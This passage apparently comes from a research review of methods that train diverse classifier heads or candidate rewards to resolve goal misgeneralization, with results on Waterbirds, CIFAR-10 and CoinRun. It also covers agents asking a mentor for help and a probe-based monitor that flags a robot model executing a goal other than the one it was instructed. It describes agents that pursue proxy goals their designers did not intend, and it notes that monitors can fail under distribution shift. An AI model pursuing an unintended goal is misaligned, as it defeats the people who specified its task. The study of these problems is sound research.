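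| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 scored 3.2 points higher than DivDis in worst-group accuracy at recognizing birds, but this gap is well within the variation between runs. It was clearly better at recovering the background labeling, leading by almost 18 points. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was about as good as DivDis on backgrounds and hardly better than ordinary training on the worst group. About half of the target pictures are conflict cases, so 0.5 was close to the ideal bound.

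Daniels and colleagues used labeled test data to decide which head to score on birds and which on backgrounds. This is reasonable for measuring whether a pair of heads has learned both rules, but a user without such labels would still have to find out which head learned which rule.

D-BAT's results varied so much between runs that its average is a poor guide to a typical run. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the methods separate labels for bird and background, and D-BAT's accuracy rose to 89.6 percent on birds and 91.8 percent on backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the background labels gave D-BAT's first model a cleaner rule for its second model to disagree with. If so, D-BAT's difficulty on ordinary Waterbirds came mostly from its first model. However, training on both labelings doesn't test whether a method can find the second feature unaided, because someone has already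 identified it.

DivDis's worst-group accuracy of 67.7 percent is also well below what Lee and colleagues reported for ordinary Waterbirds, which was 81.0 percent after tuning for average accuracy and 85.6 percent after tuning for the worst group. Daniels and colleagues tuned without any target labels, which may explain part of the difference. On the version with complete correlation, Benoit and colleagues reached 70.5 percent with DivDis, compared with Lee and colleagues' 82.4 percent. Benoit and colleagues had turned off DivDis's usual random alterations to training images and used the standard copy of Waterbirds instead of Lee and colleagues' reconstruction. Results for the same method differ by 10 points or more between implementations, so small leads in any one table are hard to trust.

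### Recovering four labelings

Most of these experiments have one intended rule and one obvious proxy. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four images matched the label in training but varied independently in the unlabeled data. For each type of image, the table shows the percent accuracy of the head that classified it best. Chance is 50 percent. The comparison method, from Teney and colleagues, penalizes similar gradients.

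| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

With four heads, DivDis recovered the digit almost perfectly but barely recovered the photograph. Its accuracy on the photographs was 53.4 percent, only 18 percent of the way from chance to the upper bound. The upper bound already accounts for how hard the photographs are to recognize at 8 by 8 pixels. When Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution, DivDis still reached only 52.7 percent on the photographs, and the gradient penalty failed on everything except the digits.

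Adding heads doesn't reliably improve the result. Benoit and colleagues trained up to five classifiers with each method on Waterbirds and Office-Home (pictures of household and office items in different styles) and saw no meaningful improvement over two. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. They suspect that averaging the disagreement loss over so many pairs of heads makes it hard to minimize, so a different way of combining the pairs might work better.

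### Disagreement over unintended features

Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement by itself guarantees very little. For example, suppose the correct label for each of four unlabeled pictures is 0. Seven heads could label them 0101, 0011, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1001 and 1111. Any two of these heads agree on at most two pictures, but no head labels more than two correctly. With $N$ pictures, where $N$ is a power of two, there can be $2N-1$ heads of which any two agree on at most half the pictures, and none is more accurate than chance.

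This is a worst case, since trained networks don't label each picture arbitrarily. Whether they find the intended rule depends on their inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues therefore checked whether the heads had learned regular rules that a network could easily pick up, even if they were not the intended ones. They labeled pictures with a head's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen pictures. If the head had labeled pictures haphazardly, the new networks would agree less often.

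They first applied this test to CIFAR-10 photographs, with networks that had no earlier training:

| Labels | Agreement between new networks | Accuracy on the intended labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.83 | 100% |
| Random on new pictures | 0.63 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% |

The heads learned rules about as regular as the intended one, but their answers matched the intended labels only slightly more often than chance. However, a person wouldn't naturally come up with either the intended rule or the proxy in this experiment. The intended rule split CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five, and a computer search found the proxy labeling.

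The results for Waterbirds are harder to dismiss, because "water bird" and "land bird" are ordinary concepts. Labels from D-BAT and DivDis led to agreement of 0.89 and 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the true bird labels. But the classifiers' worst-group accuracy was only 25.3 and 28.9 percent. The heads can therefore disagree in a consistent way without recovering the bird rule, though these results don't identify what they had learned.

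### How much depends on pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then tested ten combinations of network and pretraining on Waterbirds with complete correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for six of them. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches.

| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
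| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

Both methods did best with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet pictures, which their developers had also used. Only 4 of the 20 results, from ten combinations tested with each method, were above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it would do. On Office-Home, both methods did best with the vision transformer pretrained with labels, so the best network on one task may not be the best on another.

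But pretraining alone was not enough. With the best network, ordinary training reached 30.1 percent, and DivDis more than doubled that. Training for disagreement can make good use of features a network already has, but it seems much less able to create them.

The best network can also depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task with two proxies that each matched every training label. A ResNet-18 tends to learn one, and a multilayer perceptron, which is a simpler network, tends to learn the other. The researchers then changed only the unlabeled pictures and measured D-BAT's accuracy on the intended labels.

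| Proxy that always conflicts with the intended rule in the unlabeled data | Multilayer perceptron | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| the perceptron's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| the ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each case, the other proxy conflicted with the intended rule on half of the pictures. D-BAT's second model is trained to disagree with the first, so it learns the intended rule when the first model's proxy is wrong on every unlabeled picture. The example shows that the mix rate has no single value when there are several proxies, and the value that matters for D-BAT depends on which proxy its first model learns. The researchers built the example to produce a reversal, so it doesn't show how often one would occur in practice.

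Daniels and colleagues don't respond to Benoit and colleagues directly, but ACE addresses part of their criticism. Benoit and colleagues recommended adapting the loss to an estimate of how often the rules conflict, and ACE's adjustable bound is one way to do this. Daniels and colleagues still list sensitivity to that bound as a fundamental limitation, along with the possibility that heads disagree over unrelated features.

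The ACE paper suggests penalizing differences between how the network represents source and target images. This could keep heads from disagreeing over an irrelevant difference, such as darker target photographs. But when the correlation is complete, images on which the two rules conflict occur only in the target data, so a strong penalty could also hide the differences that separate the rules. The paper leaves this penalty for future work. It also uses a ResNet-50 for every image dataset, so its results don't show whether ACE depends less than DivDis and D-BAT on the choice of network.

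## Choosing among the candidates and acting before the choice

When two heads fit the training labels but follow different rules, somebody has to supply more information to choose between them. That information can be a new label, a judgment about a heat map, the answer to a question or a sentence describing the task. Until then, a system can try to satisfy both rules, decline to answer or ask for help.

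### How much information the choice needs

One label on a conflict case decides between two rules. For the four rules that fit the photographs of faces, two labels are enough if they come from different kinds of conflict case:

| Smiling face marked SAD | Unsmiling face marked HAPPY | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| happy | sad | expression only |
| sad | happy | word only |
| sad | sad | both required |
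| happy | happy | either suffices |

A label with two possible values can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among $N$ heads takes at least $\log_2 N$ labels. It can take more if no picture splits the heads evenly. If each picture separates only one head from the others, four heads can require three labels.

Trained heads also make mistakes, so a single label can select the wrong head. Suppose the better of two heads is right on 80 percent of the pictures where they disagree. One label on a random one of these pictures selects the better head 80 percent of the time, and a majority of three labels selects it 90 percent of the time. If the better head is right on only 60 percent of these pictures, three labels select it 65 percent of the time.

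### Which pictures to label

DivDis normally selects the pictures itself. Lee and colleagues score each unlabeled target picture $x$ by the total distance between the heads' outputs:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} |f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$$

A person labels the $m$ pictures with the highest scores, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If two heads give "happy" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 for a picture, the distance between them is 0.85, so the person labels that picture before one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

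A picture that splits four confident heads two against two produces four disagreeing pairs, while a three-against-one split produces only three, so the score favors pictures whose labels would rule out half the candidates. But it ranks each picture separately, so the top pictures may all be of the same kind. If the top sixteen are all smiling faces marked SAD, for example, their labels can't distinguish "expression only" from "either suffices".

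Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default and found that this was enough to identify the better of two heads. On the images that join digits to vehicles, one label was enough. Labeling random pictures instead worked with 32 labels. About half of those pictures are conflict cases, and the rest are of little help in choosing a head. An advantage of random selection is that people can label the pictures before the heads are trained.

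On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways to use the same number of target labels. One added the labeled pictures to the ordinary training set, and the other retrained the last layer on a balanced set. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either alternative with 128. DivDis had also trained on unlabeled target pictures, so the difference isn't purely in how well the methods use labels. Choosing a head also limits how much labels can help, because more labels can't improve the chosen head, whereas they can keep improving a classifier that trains on them.

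Choosing among the heads helps little if they are too similar. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, using target labels to choose between two independently trained networks raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.2 points over an ordinary ensemble of two networks.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of random labels needed to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

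$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. If one head follows the expression perfectly and the other follows the word perfectly, $\Delta$ equals the mix rate. For 95 percent confidence, the bound gives 36 labels at a mix rate of 0.5 and 877 at a mix rate of 0.1. The second figure is far more than perfect heads need. A single conflict case would decide between them, and 29 random pictures have a 95 percent chance of including one. The proof assumes that the pictures to label are chosen at random, so it doesn't cover pictures that DivDis picks because the heads disagree on them.

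The labels can also show that neither head is good. If two heads disagree on all 16 labeled pictures, each label matches exactly one of them. A score of 16 to 0 suggests that one head has learned something close to the intended rule, at least on pictures of this kind. With a score of 9 to 7, the heads may have split over an unrelated feature, though the method would still select the head with 9.

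Choosing a head sometimes requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a heat map method, on a training image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. A user who knows that the vehicle matters can choose a head from that one image, and six more random images were just as clear. Earlier experiments showed that heat maps are weak evidence about a single classifier. Comparing two heads is easier, because the user only has to decide which map fits the intended rule better. The comparison still requires the features to be in different parts of the image, so it wouldn't help separate an object's color from its shape.

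### Two pictures and one answer in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent. In CoinRun, a candidate rule can be a classifier that sorts situations into "reward" and "no reward", and an agent can then train on its output as if it were the real reward. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. This provided examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example contained the last two pictures of the game and a gray bar that encoded the agent's action.
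2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right. It saved the first 50 time steps of each level, or at most 2,500 in total, and received no reward.
3. The ACE algorithm compared these recordings with the training examples and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person could look at two pictures, each showing a situation with a high score under one candidate, and choose the one that deserved the reward.
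5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. This was only 0.05 percent of the 200 million steps in the original training.

They also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the question and maximized the average of the two candidates. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels with coin collected | Points above random rightward moves |
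|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Coin candidate, after one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares the agents' coin-collection rates after subtracting the rate for random rightward moves, which leaves 16.20 percentage points against 3.63. Without the subtraction, the agent collected the coin about 21 percent more often. It missed the coin in 28.30 percent of levels, compared with 40.87 percent for the standard agent, a reduction of about 31 percent.

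The ACE agent's behavior in individual levels suggests that it was seeking the coin. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In another, the standard agent stayed at the left near some monsters, while the ACE agent went straight to a coin in front of them. These examples were hand-picked, but they are consistent with the ACE agent's higher coin rate.

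### Whether the CoinRun result solves the problem

The paper's results support the claim that one agent got the coin substantially more often after choosing between two candidate rewards. The paper's title makes the broader claim that it solves goal misgeneralization.

With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of each rate is only about 0.2 points, so random variation in the test levels can't explain a gap of 12.57 points. But another training run might produce less useful candidates, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how much the result varies across training seeds or different sets of 50 exploration levels.

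The remaining failures are also hard to interpret. The ACE agent failed to get the coin in about 14,150 of the 50,000 levels, and the paper doesn't report how often it died, got stuck, ran out of time or passed the coin. If it mostly died on the way to the coin, it may have the right goal but lack the skill to achieve it. If it often ran past the coin, its reward is probably still wrong in some situations.

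Training two more agents for the same 100,000 steps would have helped to separate these explanations. An agent trained with the true coin reward would have shown how much of the shortfall came from errors in the candidate. One trained with the right-hand-end candidate would have shown how much of the improvement came from extra practice in the new levels.

The abstract says that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but the best agent, though it received no reward from the game, was told by a person which reward was correct. Without that information, the improvement over the standard agent was 6.29 points, and the information added another 6.28. Armstrong and colleagues expect later versions to choose the correct reward themselves. Without another source of information, such a version would have to rely on a built-in preference,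 which could be wrong in the next task.

One answer was enough only because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two. Like the label for the cow in the desert, that answer would not have excluded a compound rule such as "coin or right-hand end". The person also judges only pictures, which may not reveal an error in the function behind them. For example, the function could give a high score to other yellow objects as well as the coin, and the two pictures wouldn't show this. Further training might then lead the agent to those objects.

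Other researchers couldn't check these details because the paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain the algorithm. Daniels and colleagues later published the ACE loss for classifiers. It shows one way to produce the candidates, but publishing it doesn't reproduce the CoinRun experiment.

In the paper, a person chooses between ACE's two hypotheses, since the new levels came without rewards and the recordings don't reveal whether the coin or the right-hand end is correct. Kahn (2023) made the choice sound more automatic in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, writing that ACE tests which hypothesis better accounts for the new data. Kahn also reports that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many exploration levels and wants the algorithm to work the first time it encounters a conflict case. Noticing the conflict that early would be useful, but the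 agent would still need to find out which rule was intended.

### Pursuing both rewards

An agent that can't yet tell which reward is correct can sometimes earn both. Averaging the candidates, as the prudent agent did, gives the expected reward if each is equally likely to be right, but it can still lead the agent to give up one reward entirely. Maximizing the sum of the rewards' logarithms is more cautious, because it strongly penalizes plans that do badly on either candidate.

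Suppose the level continues after the agent gets the coin, and three plans have these chances of success:

| Plan | Reaches the end | Gets the coin | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go only for the end | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.525** | −2.35 |
| Try for both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | **−1.39** |
| Go only for the coin | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.475 | −2.47 |

Averaging selects the plan that goes only for the end, while the sum of logarithms selects the more cautious plan of trying for both. Compared with going only for the end, trying for both raises the agent's chance of success from 10 to 50 percent if the coin is the goal, but lowers it from 95 to 50 percent if the end is the goal.

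Averages also depend on the scale of each reward, so multiplying one of two candidates by 10 makes the average depend mostly on that one. The sum of logarithms doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a candidate by 10 adds the same constant to every plan's score. However, a plan with no chance of satisfying one candidate gets a score of minus infinity, so designers usually need to set a minimum value, which affects how cautious the agent is.

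Caution can be harmful if one candidate is meaningless. Suppose the heads split over an unrelated feature, and one candidate rewards the agent for staying in dark parts of the level. Averaging gives this candidate half the weight. The sum of logarithms gives it nearly a veto, because the agent would avoid any plan that spends almost no time in the dark.

The logarithms are also harder to use in training. PPO maximizes the expected value of a sum of rewards, but the table uses the logarithm of each plan's overall chance of success. Taking the logarithm of each attempt's result instead would give minus infinity whenever the agent missed one of the goals. Designers would have to change the training method as well as the reward.

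Even averaging the two rewards can make a CoinRun agent much less likely to get the coin. In the usual version of the game, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent can earn both rewards only by reaching the right-hand end first and then coming back for the coin. Suppose an agent that goes directly to the coin gets it 90 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.45. If it goes to the end first, it reaches the end 80 percent of the time and gets the coin 50 percent of the time, for an average of 0.65, so averaging favors the longer route. This effect could explain part of the gap between 65.42 and 71.70 percent, if the levels in that experiment also ended when the agent touched the coin.

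### Abstaining when the heads disagree

A classifier that sees a smiling face marked SAD can decline to answer and pass the photograph to a person, since it can't compromise between "happy" and "sad". Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are conflict cases, and one head follows the expression perfectly while the other follows the word perfectly. The classifier refers those 100 and gets the other 900 right. A classifier that committed to one head would make either no errors or 100, depending on which rule the designers wanted.

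Abstaining requires less of the heads than choosing between them. Heads that follow "both required" and "either suffices" also disagree on every conflict case, so the classifier would refer the same 100 photographs. But neither head would be worth selecting if the intended rule were to go by the expression. Unnecessary disagreement is a bigger problem when the classifier abstains, though, because a person has to check every ordinary photograph on which the heads disagree.

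Agreement among the heads is reassuring only if they cover the serious candidates. Pagliardini and colleagues aim for an ensemble spread across the possible solutions, so that some member is close to the correct one. If they achieved this, unanimous answers would be fairly safe. But if all the networks classify by the background, they will agree on a confident wrong answer about a water bird on land.

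Daniels and colleagues suggest keeping the whole ensemble to get better estimates of uncertainty, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* uses diverse ensembles to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting conflict cases. A dark photograph of a smiling face marked HAPPY may be unfamiliar, but every fitting rule in the table gives it the same label. Someone may still have to choose between the rules to label a clear photograph of a smiling face marked SAD, even if all its parts are familiar.

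### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent in a game can't simply decline to act, because it gets no reward for standing still. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could ask for help instead. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one time step.

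Five of Trinh and colleagues' methods had the agent ask for help when it seemed uncertain about its next action, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. To decide what counted as low, they recorded these values in ordinary levels. A threshold at the 10th percentile made the agent ask for help in about 10 percent of time steps in the new levels. They tested each method in 1,000 levels and compared methods that made the agent ask equally often.

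All five methods did better than an agent with no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it encountered a coin in the middle of the level. This makes sense if the agent has learned to go right, because seeing a coin gives it no reason to doubt which way to move. Its action probabilities measure its uncertainty about how to follow the rule it learned, rather than whether that rule is correct.

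Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unusual inputs. It trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, then measures how far each new observation falls from the center. The method worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw pictures, perhaps because a coin takes up few pixels. Even so, the requests for help didn't coincide with coins in the middle of the level.

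Asking the mentor for help at random did significantly better than the five methods based on action probabilities and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the mentor earlier in the level, before the agent had passed the coin. Any improvement from help should therefore be compared with the improvement from random requests, since the mentor can raise the score without the agent recognizing when it needs help.

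They trained two more policies directly on the new levels to see how much better the timing of calls to the mentor could be. These policies did far better than the other methods, but they had information that a real system wouldn't have before deployment. The table shows how often each one asked for help.

| Input to the policy | Coin visible | No coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
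| Original agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given raw pictures learned to ask when it saw a coin. The policy given the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the features came from the network's second-to-last layer. An earlier layer could still contain information about the coin, as Hilton and colleagues found in a different CoinRun agent. Probing or editing the network would test this more directly.

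Two candidate rewards could provide a better signal for when to ask for help. The agent could ask when the best action under one reward is a bad action under the other, as when it is about to jump over a coin. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this signal. Having two candidates would also let the agent ask about the goal instead of the next action. An agent that asks for help on 5 percent of steps makes 10 requests in a 200-step level, whereas the ACE agent used one answer about the reward for all 50,000 test levels.

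Trinh and colleagues didn't penalize the agent for each request, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts $\alpha\bar{R}$ from the agent's reward for each step under the expert's control. $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, $\bar{R}$ is 0.1, so each step of help subtracts 0.05 points when $\alpha$ is 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero on average.

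The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than 3, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. The study includes CoinRun, but the new levels differ in difficulty, not in the position of the coin, so they don't test goal misgeneralization.

Danesh and colleagues can't use the new levels in advance, so they tune their methods by simulation in the training levels, where a deliberately weakened agent asks the fully trained one for help. This can teach an agent to ask when it lacks skill. But the tuning would be a problem if the coin were always at the right-hand end of the training levels, because the simulation would include no levels where reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end conflict, and the simulated expert would follow the proxy too.

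### Stating the intended rule in words

A sentence such as "get the coin, wherever it is" can give more information than a choice between two pictures. It can rule out candidates that training never produced, and designers can write it without waiting for a conflict case. A model that understands both pictures and text could use the sentence to label the most informative images or to choose between two candidate rewards. Kahn reports that, conversely, a language model might in future describe the objective that ACE had found. If the description was accurate, a person could then object to "reach the lower right corner" before the agent acted on it.

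A model must connect the words to the right feature, and its own training data may have been ambiguous. The vision-language models that Sarridis and colleagues tested received their categories as text, yet many still confused city cars with country cars when the background was unusual. Misleading text in a photograph can also change a model's answer. A model asked whether a person is smiling might respond to the word SAD printed on the photograph, which is the proxy the designers want to exclude.

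*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studies a related problem in OpenVLA, a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper defines the *executed goal* as the first of a fixed list of goals that becomes true and stays true for five time steps or until the episode ends. A run violates the instruction if the executed goal differs from the instructed one, and counts as a stall if none of the listed goals becomes true. This separates doing the wrong task from failing to do any task, much as the CoinRun experiments separate reaching the wall from dying on the way.

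The paper also trains a probe to read the goal from the model's internal activity and uses it in a monitor that flags violations. The monitor's alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses past examples to control the average error rate. The paper notes that such guarantees can fail when conditions change, which is also when conflict cases are most likely to appear. Designers who state the rule in words therefore still need to test the system on conflict cases, including any the monitor did not flag.
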